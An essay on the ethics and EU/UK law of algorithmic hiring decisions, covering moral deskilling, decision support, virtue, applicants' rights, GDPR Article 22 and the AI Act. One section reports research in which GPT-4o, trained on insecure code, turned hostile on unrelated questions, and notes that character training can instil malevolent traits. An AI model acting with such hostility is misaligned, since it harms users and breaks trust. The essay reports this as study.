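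The colonoscopy result may still be relevant to ethics. Perhaps the doctors could recognise an adenoma as well as ever but were looking less carefully. If so, they had become less conscientious, and conscientiousness is a virtue. The study cannot distinguish this from a loss of skill.

The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, argues that these technologies are too new and powerful for researchers to wait for a long-term study of moral skill. It proposes philosophical analysis and psychological experiments instead. An employer could run a modest test of its own by randomly assigning new recruiters to work with or without the ranking for six months, then giving them all the same 20 invented files, some with unfair recommendations attached, and seeing who objects.

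### Support that answers and support that asks

Software can support a moral decision without making it. Poszler and Lange reviewed 45 publications on how intelligent decision support affects people's ethical decisions, and distinguish two approaches. Process-led support takes the user through the considerations and leaves the conclusion to her. Answer-led support steers her towards a conclusion that fits values chosen beforehand, either by her or by the programmers. (They call the two "process-oriented" and "outcome-oriented" navigation.)

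Suppose the recruiter has to choose between Ruth, who has more experience, and Daniel, who is better at teamwork.

| What the software provides | Process-led support | Answer-led support |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sets out the case for and against each applicant | Reminds her of the company's hiring duties |
| Analysis | Asks for her reasons and points out gaps in them | Checks her choice against values entered earlier |
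| Advice | Suggests how to carry out the choice she has made | Recommends Daniel |

One proposed process-led system would warn users when they seem too tired or stressed to decide well. Another would ask, "Would you like to see your decision reported in the newspaper?" A third, SocrAI, is modelled on Socrates and would question users until they had worked out their own view. Poszler and Lange expect process-led support to cause less moral deskilling because the user keeps practising. They present this as a proposition for others to test, since only five of the 45 publications were empirical.

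The nearest good evidence comes from a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), who gave nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give them answers. Others used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. During practice, the first group scored 48 per cent better than pupils without AI, and the second group 127 per cent better. But in an exam without AI, the first group scored 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it, while the second group scored about the same as those pupils. So the hints seem to have prevented the harm without producing a lasting benefit. Useful hints are easier to write for mathematics, which has right answers, than they would be for Ruth and Daniel.

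Process-led support is also less neutral than Poszler and Lange suggest because, as with any descriptive system, somebody has to choose what it mentions and asks. A system that always asks about cost but never about fairness would train the recruiter to think about cost. If she starts with bad values, careful questioning may only make her apply them more consistently, an objection the review takes from Volkman and Gabriels.

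Answer-led support is still sometimes better. A doctor dividing scarce drugs among patients at three in the morning may need a clear rule more than a conversation. If the hospital has publicly agreed to treat the sickest first, software that applies the rule may protect patients from mistakes she makes because she is tired. The recruiter has more time, at least for the 20 people on her list. She could write down her own five names and her reasons before the software shows its ranking, then discuss any differences with a colleague. Neither kind of support gives her practice in judging the other 980, because she never sees them.

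The supplier usually chooses between the two approaches. *The Engineer as an Educator* argues that engineers should treat the users of their projects as teachers treat students. A supplier that took this seriously would ask whether recruiters make better judgements after using its product for a year, as well as whether they work faster. Few customers are likely to pay extra for a product that improves recruiters' judgement, which is one reason to look at the organisation as well as the individual.

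### Virtue in an organisation

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the most influential account of how organisations help or hinder virtue. It depends on what he calls a practice, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or medicine. A practice has internal goods, which people can get only by taking part and trying to do it well. Money, power and prestige are external goods, which people can also get in other ways. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child by paying her in sweets. She has every reason to cheat as long as she wants only the sweets, but once she enjoys the game itself, cheating would defeat her own purpose.

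Practices need institutions to survive. Nursing needs hospitals, and hospitals need money. But an institution that pursues external goods too eagerly can corrupt the practice it houses. If the reports about their 1 per cent target are true, UnitedHealth's managers corrupted the work of the doctors who reviewed patients' care in this way. MacIntyre counted architecture as a practice but not bricklaying, and recruitment may fall somewhere in between. A good recruiter can still take pride in finding work that suits someone, but a company that pays her only for filling posts quickly gives her little reason to try.

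*Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI* (Giarmoleo, Pablo and colleagues, 2026) applies MacIntyre's account to hospitals that use AI and adds the idea of relational goods, such as trust and mutual recognition, which people can create and enjoy only together. It describes three kinds of organisation. The first avoids AI for fear of harming relationships, and may leave patients waiting longer for care. The second adopts AI regardless of the consequences, and its nurses follow protocols and have little time to comfort patients. The third uses AI to improve both efficiency and relationships, for example by having software read scans so that doctors can spend more time with patients.

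The third kind is defined by its success, so a hospital cannot learn from the definition how to achieve it. Giarmoleo and colleagues acknowledge that human supervision can slow down a diagnosis, and say that leaders need practical wisdom to decide how much delay to accept. Their more specific advice is that leaders should be open about how the hospital uses AI and give doctors a real part in decisions about it. Their article is theoretical, and the studies they cite mostly record what clinicians and managers expect from AI. It would help to know whether patients trust their doctors more in hospitals that follow this advice.

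A virtue is a stable disposition, so one sign of virtue in a company would be that it keeps its good habits under pressure. Suppose a company has its recruiter read every application with a career break. If the number of vacancies doubles and the head of recruitment quietly drops this step, the company was careful only while it was convenient.

Hagendorff asks which traits would lead the people who build AI to meet the principles that recur in published AI guidelines, such as fairness, transparency and safety, without being told to. He identifies four basic virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. Two more, prudence and fortitude, help people live up to these. Prudence includes the ability to notice one's own biases, and fortitude is the courage to hold to one's ideals under pressure. In the hiring case, a just engineer would test the model for a penalty on career breaks before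 anyone asked. A prudent one would be suspicious if the model passed a test at the first attempt on the day before the deadline. One with fortitude would report a failed test to a manager who wanted to release the product.

The method is limited because virtues derived from guidelines will have the same gaps as the guidelines, and one of Harris's main reasons for turning to virtue was that rules leave things out. Hagendorff's list seems more useful for explaining why published principles so often fail, since people need a motive to follow them.

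### Does the situation matter more than character?

Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and John Doris, doubt that character explains much of what people do. Supporters of this view, called situationism, often cite an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973). Forty seminary students each walked to another building to give a short talk, and on the way passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who had plenty of time, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. Whether their talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

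If being a few minutes late can have that effect on future clergymen, a company should probably not rely on its recruiter's kindness when she has 144 seconds for each file. On this view, it should spend its money on time and incentives and disregard character.

Hagendorff accepts much of the evidence that situations can overwhelm character. He lists time pressure, tiredness, money, colleagues and authority among the forces that can override people's ethical concerns. His answer is fortitude, which is puzzling, because if situations overwhelm character, they should overwhelm fortitude too. His practical proposals are more convincing. They mostly change the situation, for example by reducing stress and time pressure and by choosing managers who set a good example.

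Defenders of virtue can reply that researchers observed each student only once in the seminary experiment. It shows that hurry affects how many people help, but it doesn't show whether the same people would help on most occasions. Aristotle would not have been surprised that few people are reliably virtuous. Hagendorff also cites a meta-analysis that connects unethical decisions at work with characteristics of the individual, the issue and the organisation, so we don't have to choose a single explanation.

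Incentives can backfire. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), several Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt some obligation to the staff and now felt they were paying for a service. If so, a sense of obligation had kept some parents punctual, and the fine removed it. A company that fines its reviewer for each missed error might likewise find that the reviewer misses more.

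The situationists seem right that the company should start with the reviewers' working conditions. It could test this by giving the same reviewers 40 files on some days and 200 on others. If each reviewer catches a much larger share of the errors on the quiet days, and the differences between reviewers are small, changing the workload will help more than hiring better people. But someone has to decide to run the test and pay for the extra time, probably while under pressure to cut costs. A virtuous head of recruitment is useful mainly because she arranges the work so that her staff can do it well without heroic effort.

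### Can an AI system have virtues?

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp (2022) argue that a company can't acquire virtue by buying an AI system. For Aristotle, a virtuous person performs the right actions, with the right feelings, and in the right way, which includes choosing them for good reasons. Constantinescu and Crisp think that AI systems fail all three requirements, and so can only behave as a virtuous person would. A chatbot may write a considerate rejection letter, but it does so without feeling sorry for the applicant or choosing to be considerate because she matters.

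The requirement about feelings is the hardest for an AI system to meet, and whether a system could meet it depends on unsettled questions about consciousness. Someone who treats feelings as less important could say that a system has a virtue in a weaker sense if it responds reliably to the right considerations. The argument about action is easier to resist on this view, because the system's conduct would depend on something like reasons. But the company's hiring model does not have a virtue even in this weaker sense, because it responds to a career break in the same way whatever its cause.

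AI developers now try to train something like character into language models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic hopes Claude will be wise and virtuous, and the constitution relies more on good judgement than on strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. No developer can write a rule for every request, which resembles Harris's reason for looking beyond codes.

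*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how such training can work. The researchers write a description of the character they want. A model given this description answers many questions, and the researchers train a second model to prefer those answers to its own. The second model then writes about its character and holds conversations with itself, and they train it further on these texts. They tried 11 characters on three openly available models. The trained models were harder to talk out of their characters than models that were only instructed to play them.

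This is evidence of a fairly stable disposition, which is part of what virtue requires. But one of the 11 characters was malevolent, so the method can instil vices just as well. The method also can't show whether a model acts for good reasons or has only learned to talk like a good character.

Training a model in one bad habit can also unexpectedly give it others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no such answers. Aristotle thought that a person can't fully have one virtue without the others, and these models' bad habits seem to be connected in a loosely similar way. A supplier that trains a hiring agent to take one improper shortcut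 may therefore affect how the agent treats applicants in general.

A company choosing between two AI hiring agents has good reason to prefer the one that keeps behaving well under pressure, whether or not we call this virtue. The company still has to test how that agent treats applicants with career breaks, because an agent that writes kindly to them may also rank them low.

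## Moral claims of the person decided about

The applicant ranked 21st, whom we can call Nadia, missed the recruiter's list by one place and received a kindly worded rejection. If the company has wronged her, the kind wording doesn't remedy that. Whether it has wronged her depends on what rights she has.

### What a moral right is

A moral right is a claim that puts someone else under a duty. Philosophers, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, distinguish such claims from liberties. Nadia is at liberty to apply for the job, which means only that she does nothing wrong by applying. If she has a right to an explanation, the company does wrong by refusing her one.

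Ordinary gains in efficiency also don't justify violating a right, though an emergency can override most rights. For example, saving £10,000 a year would not justify the company deleting every application from people over 50.

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. These limits impose burdens, so each right needs a good argument, and Vredenburgh sets three tests. The limit must protect a weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and its burdens must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject them.

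Nadia has no right to the job, because any argument for such a right would also apply to other good applicants. She may still have rights over how the company decides.

### An explanation

Nadia would need an explanation not to make the decision her own, as the recruiter did, but for what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This means presenting her interests to the people in charge, adapting her conduct to their rules, and holding them accountable for mistakes. She can hardly do any of this without knowing the rules.

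Vredenburgh's main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the American employment regulator that the tests were discriminatory. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known how to act on the result. Vredenburgh concludes that applicants need the reasons for a rule as well as evidence of how it affected them.

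The explanation Vredenburgh has in mind is fairly general. The company would state its main rules, say why it thinks they are appropriate, and describe what people usually have to do to meet them. It would not have to explain how it reached Nadia's result. Vredenburgh cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Many recipients had seasonal work, so the system sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the system had handled their own case. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts, who could notice when many people brought the same complaint.

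Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what matters. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. In the hiring case, an auditor with thousands of results would probably find a penalty on career breaks long before Nadia did. But auditors need to know what to look for, and they can learn this from the complaints of people who understand the rules.

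Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, object that a general right to explanation would make some decisions worse. Nobody can fix the criteria for these decisions in advance, because the decision-maker has to discover them along the way. A manager may be right that a candidate would suit the team without being able to state a rule that applicants could check, and he would choose worse if he could act only on reasons he could state and prove. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may justify a detailed explanation in particular cases. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, develop the argument from trust. They reject the idea that informed consent is a single, completed transaction, especially when a business later uses the data for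 something else. If a company trained its next model on an applicant's CV, for example, she could fairly ask how the company had used it.

Vredenburgh's argument is about hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. She leaves open how far it applies to the labour market, and she treats one employer's decision as less serious than a refusal of credit. The argument therefore gives Nadia a rather weak claim against this company, unless every employer she applies to uses the same model.

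### A decision by a person

Even if the company explained its rules perfectly, Nadia could object that nobody had read her application. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives the best reason to take this objection seriously. He describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can do this meaningfully. Suppose Nadia has had five jobs in five years because she worked for small theatres that each closed after a season. A recruiter could see at once that these job changes were no evidence about her loyalty, even without having seen such a case before.

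In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. He argues that people already take part in a machine's decision by choosing the data, the features and the goal, so it differs from a human decision mainly in when they take part. People also supply the reasons for a machine's decision in advance, which makes those reasons harder to adjust afterwards to favour someone, while human officials often give no reasons at all. Huq describes how, in 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgement, which found them far less often.

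Timing matters more than Huq allows, though. Someone who chose the model's features last year could not have considered Nadia's theatres. But giving her a human decision at the end may not help much, because reviewers often accept what the software recommends. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also warn that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision.

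Huq writes mostly about the state, but he lists hiring among the decisions that machines could plausibly make, because employers hire often and have plenty of past data. But he also says that machines are unsuitable where nobody has a sound idea of what to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. By that standard, hiring is less suitable for machines than he suggests, because someone first has to decide what counts as success in the job.

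Binns also warns that people may apply human judgement unevenly. Only the 20 of the 1,000 applicants who reach the recruiter's list get individual justice. Applicants with unusual careers need it most but are probably the least likely to reach the list.

### Statistics and the individual

Nadia might also complain that the company judged her by how people like her tend to behave. Susienka puts the complaint this way in *Bearing the Moral Weight*: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues similarly that in courts, the law's commitment to individual justice conflicts with predictions that get their authority from whole populations.

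Susienka goes too far in adding that probabilities give no information about an individual case. If nine in ten people with a certain certificate can weld, an employer who knows only that an applicant holds it has good reason to expect that she can weld too. A recruiter who infers competence from ten years' experience is also generalising from other people.

In a more plausible version of the claim, which Huq takes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, decision-makers should use all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. A model could sometimes do this better than a tired recruiter. The company's model fails this standard if it ignored a covering letter in which Nadia explained her short jobs, because the company already had the letter.

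The claim is stronger when the decision rests on something the person is thought to have done. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show why. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past, sees the screen and also believes it is blue. If both are wrong, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. The difference is that only her belief depended on what the screen actually showed.

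Suppose a company's software rejects Nadia, a job applicant, for cheating in an online test because 90 per cent of people who finish that quickly have cheated. She would have got the same result if she were honest and quick, so honesty gave her no protection. Statistics may be the only way to predict whether she will stay for three years, but an accusation needs evidence that would have been different if she were innocent. Huq replies that such evidence matters for deterrence, which is the institution's concern and not the individual's. But Nadia surely has her own interest in being able to avoid a penalty by behaving well.

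### Proxies and discrimination

Some generalisations are objectionable even when they are accurate. An employer discriminates if it treats people worse because of their sex, race or a similar characteristic. It can also discriminate through a proxy, a feature that stands in for something else. A supplier may delete applicants' sex from the data, but if more women than men have taken career breaks, a penalty on breaks will still lower women's average score. Employers also choose proxies deliberately, and Vredenburgh mentions those who treat a low credit score as a sign that someone is untrustworthy. The score is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness, and applicants can't easily detect that it is being used this way.

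Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the model's top 20 contains 12 men and eight women. The model has selected 2.4 per cent of the men and 1.6 per cent of the women, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat anything below four-fifths as evidence of discrimination. One list is very weak evidence, because 20 coin tosses often produce 12 heads. But if 50 such lists together contained 600 men and 400 women, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Nadia can't see this pattern from her own rejection.

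The case for this right is that discrimination treats some people as counting for less, and often adds to disadvantages that earlier discrimination created. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that where society is already unjust in this way, algorithms alone can't identify relevantly similar cases well enough. For example, two applicants may each have taken five years over a three-year degree, one because he failed his exams and the other because she worked nights to pay for it. A model given only the dates will treat them alike.

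Almost every useful feature is more common in some groups than in others, so a model without proxies might have nothing left to use. A lifting test for warehouse staff favours men, but may still be fair if the job consists of lifting. The claim therefore can't be to equal results. More plausibly, a criterion may disadvantage a group only if it measures something the job needs and no less harmful criterion would work as well. The penalty on career breaks meets neither condition.

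Employers have to choose between measures of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had given a higher-risk label to about 45 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white ones. The supplier replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, because if the recorded rate of reoffending differs between two groups, an imperfect test can't in general give its scores the same meaning for both and also have the same error rates for both.

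*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups express the same moral concerns at an abstract level, even though they seem to clash here. If so, an employer choosing a measure should ask why the groups' rates differ.

### Accuracy

Perhaps Nadia's objection is only that the company made the wrong decision. A right to an accurate decision would often support using the model. Suppose a recruiter who read every application would wrongly reject 30 of every 100 suitable applicants, and the model would wrongly reject only 20. Someone who knew she was suitable, but not how either would assess her, would choose the model. If the company had to use the recruiter, ten more of every 100 suitable applicants would be wrongly rejected so that everyone could have a human reader.

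Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" on similar grounds. At a minimum, the machine should not depend on flawed training data and should meet the usual standards of its industry. He adds that machines may sometimes spare people humiliation, for example when people claim welfare benefits.

It isn't clear that an employer owes applicants accuracy. A café owner who hires a friendly barista over a more skilful one may be making a mistake, but she hasn't obviously wronged anyone, because getting the right person is mostly her own concern. Still, an employer that invites people to spend an evening on an application seems to owe it to them not to handle their applications carelessly.

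This weaker claim helps Nadia. Privacy International found that identical CVs can get different scores. If the company's scores vary this way by half a point, and Nadia missed the list by a tenth of a point, there is no real difference between 20th and 21st place. The recruiter could read the applications of everyone within half a point of the cut-off, or the company could draw lots among them. Drawing lots would be more honest than ranking these applicants, because the scores can't reliably separate them, though it may sound less respectful.

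### Who bears the weight of a decision

Susienka thinks that a machine's decision lacks recognition respect even if the machine is always right. Recognition respect is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply as moral agents. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, the defendant deserves a person who understands what this means for him, endorses the decision as her own, and tells him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Software can't do this, and someone who only reports what the software concluded doesn't do it either. She doubts that a power to override the system is enough, since officials will rarely use it and will feel less responsible for the result.

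She thinks the decision-makers lose something too, because a judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself is more likely to ask whether the law should allow it.

Organisations have long made serious decisions by formula. Universities admit students on their exam marks, and transplant services use points to rank patients for donated organs. An organ matters more than almost any job, but few patients would feel more respected if a surgeon studied each of them and chose. Many would suspect favouritism. The formula is acceptable because people argued over it, adopted it for reasons they can give, and left a doctor to talk to the patient. If this is right, dignity requires someone to take responsibility for the rule and someone to talk to the person affected, but not a fresh human judgement in every case.

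Susienka could reply that nobody chose the weights in the company's model, but, as with attributability, someone with authority could examine and adopt them.

Susienka's argument also concerns people who already have duties to each other, such as doctors and patients, judges and defendants, or fellow citizens. Nobody at the company has met Nadia, and losing one job opportunity is much less serious than going to prison. The argument would apply much more strongly if the company used software to dismiss someone who had worked there for 20 years. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that people with good reason to expect a biased judge may prefer a machine.

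### One error at five employers

Losing one opportunity is more serious for Nadia if the same error excludes her from all the others. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single employer does not usually wrong the applicant, who can try elsewhere. The moral problem arises when the same algorithm, or several algorithms trained on the same data, arbitrarily excludes her from a wide range of opportunities.

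Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects a suitable applicant with probability 0.2.

| How the employers decide | Chance that all five reject a suitable applicant | People shut out, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent processes | 0.2⁵ = 0.032% | About 3 |
| Four share a system, one decides independently | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | About 400 |
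| All five share a system and its errors | 20% | About 2,000 |

The employers make about 10,000 wrongful rejections in every row, so counting errors alone would not show how the rows differ. Nearly everyone gets at least one fair chance in the first row because the errors are spread widely, while 2,000 people get no fair chance in the last row.

Real employers were never fully independent, because recruiters share prejudices too, but the table still shows how much one different process can help. Random checks also help. Suppose all five employers share the system, but at each one a recruiter reads a random one in ten of the rejected applications and always recognises a suitable applicant. The share of people shut out then falls from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.9⁵).

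It is hard to say who has a duty to do this. Each employer denied Nadia only one job, and may not know what software the others use. The supplier does know, so it seems best placed to warn them or vary its models. The exclusion also strengthens her claim to an explanation. If she can't avoid the model, she is subject to the kind of institution Vredenburgh had in mind.

### When the claims conflict

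Suppose the recruiter looks one place below her list, likes Nadia's letter, and adds her. The applicant ranked 22nd wrote an equally good letter and could fairly ask why the recruiter stopped at 21. Adding Nadia gives her individual justice but treats applicants inconsistently, and Binns counts consistency as a separate dimension of justice. Letting rejected applicants ask for a human review has a similar problem. If 98 of the 980 asked, reading their applications would take a manageable five hours or so, but those who asked would probably be the most confident or the best advised. Preventing discrimination can also conflict with privacy, since the company can't easily test for a penalty on women or ethnic minorities unless applicants say which groups they belong to.

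Vredenburgh's three tests offer a way to rank the claims. For a first application to one employer, the result might look like this.

| Claim, strongest first | Weight of the interest | Would something else protect it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from discrimination | Heavy | No | Regular testing |
| Care over accuracy | Moderate | Partly, if other employers decide differently | Testing, and reading borderline cases |
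| Explanation of the rules | Moderate | Partly, through audits | Low |
| Use of the information she supplied | Moderate | Partly, through a review on request | Some reading |
| Human decision | Light | Mostly, through the other claims | 50 hours per vacancy |

Others could reasonably order the middle three differently. The ranking matters because a company can't make up for failing a strong claim by doing well on a weak one. If its model penalises career breaks without good reason, explaining the penalty clearly doesn't make it acceptable. Once the company has met the stronger claims, it can weigh the weaker ones against the recruiter's time. On this ranking, Nadia can insist that the company test for discrimination and treat a difference of a tenth of a point as a tie, but she can't insist that someone read all 1,000 applications.

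The order would change for the employee of 20 years. She could lose her home if she lost that job, and she has a relationship with the people who would have to tell her. A human decision about one person might take an afternoon, so it would move close to the top of the order.

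## Legal rights of affected people and of staff who object

Nadia, who came 21st, has a weak moral claim to have a person read her application, but European Union law protects that claim fairly strongly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids companies from making important decisions about people by software alone. British and American rules are mostly more permissive.

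### When software alone has decided

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If the hiring company is in the EU, it therefore needs an exception for the 980 applications it rejected unread. An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let her ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

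Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The company would more likely argue that it could not fill the post without the software. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection regulators accepted this argument for a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications. The company's argument is weaker because it had 1,000 applications and could have read them in 50 hours.

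The company might also say that the model only produces scores, and the supplier might say that its customers make the decisions. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

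The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score that only the agency understood, and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The Court also described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

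The hiring company rejects every applicant ranked below 20th, so it can't plausibly describe the score as mere preparation for a decision. The supplier's position is less clear. SCHUFA itself decided how to score people, but if a supplier only runs the model on its customer's instructions, the customer may have most of the legal duties. The ruling could also apply to the 15 applicants whom the recruiter turned down. If she picks the model's top five for nearly every vacancy, they could argue that she also draws strongly on the score.

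### What the company must explain

The applicant ranked 400th would want to know why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit assessor told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

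The Court of Justice held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data about her would have changed the result.

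The company could meet that standard by telling the applicant that she would have come 12th without her career break. This is more specific than the general account of the rules that Vredenburgh thinks companies owe people, and more useful to the applicant, because it shows what lowered her ranking. She would know what to challenge, though not whether the penalty was justified.

A company that claims its methods are a trade secret must still give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Enforcement can be slow. The customer won her case in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

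### How a reviewer can take a decision outside the right

Suppose the company now hires a reviewer to approve every rejection, who handles 200 files a day and spends 144 seconds on each. The company can then claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated. If a court agreed, applicants would lose the protection of Article 22, including the right to have a person intervene. They would also lose the right to an explanation just described, because the Court tied it to automated decisions.

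The Irish Data Protection Commission's web page *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when no human intervenes, and a company might take one click to count as intervention. The stricter 2018 guidelines require more than a token gesture. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data.

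Courts have applied a similar test. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, describes how four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

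The law is unclear when human review of a decision falls somewhere between symbolic and real. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, will partly address this with its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. That right covers decisions a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person was fully involved.

| What happens to the 980 | Solely automated under Article 22? | Source of a right to an explanation |
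|---|---|---|
| Software sends the rejections | Yes | GDPR |
| The recruiter approves them all with one click | Almost certainly | GDPR |
| A reviewer spends 144 seconds on each and may overrule the model | Disputed | GDPR or, later, AI Act |
| The recruiter reads each application and also considers the score | Probably not | Later, AI Act |

An applicant can't see whether the reviewer or the model decided her case. The company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, so a regulator could ask how long the reviewer spends on each file and how often she disagrees with the model. If the reviewer has approved 5,000 rejections in a row, the company will struggle to show that she is making the decisions.

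### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. It feared that automated decisions would become the default in employment and credit.

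In April 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, discussed a compromise. According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the preamble would still state that a decision can be "necessary" even if automation isn't the only way to make it. This could matter a great deal to Nadia, because the 50 hours of reading that the company avoided would no longer count so clearly against it.

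None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

The package could also make evidence harder to get. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the Commission's proposals to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims. In one, six Uber drivers had used their right of access to find out how the company's software handled matching, pricing and ratings. Under the proposals, an employer could resist such a request because the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute is part of the trade union movement, and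 the Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Still, applicants who suspect discrimination usually want their data as evidence for a dispute.

### The AI Act from December 2027

The AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

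Under Article 26, the company, as deployer, must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. Four of the five conditions for useful review described earlier have some counterpart in these duties: information, competence, authority and perhaps time, as a form of support. But the company doesn't need a person to read each application. Someone could oversee the system as a whole without reading any of the 980 rejected applications, so the Act doesn't replace Article 22 of the GDPR.

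These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April 2026 that the Parliament and the Council both wanted these dates. An applicant would be unwise to count on Article 86 before the end of 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those postponed. One could still argue that it already applies, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

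### Britain and the American states

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. So in Britain the company could lawfully reject Nadia's application without anyone reading it, but would have to reconsider if she asked.

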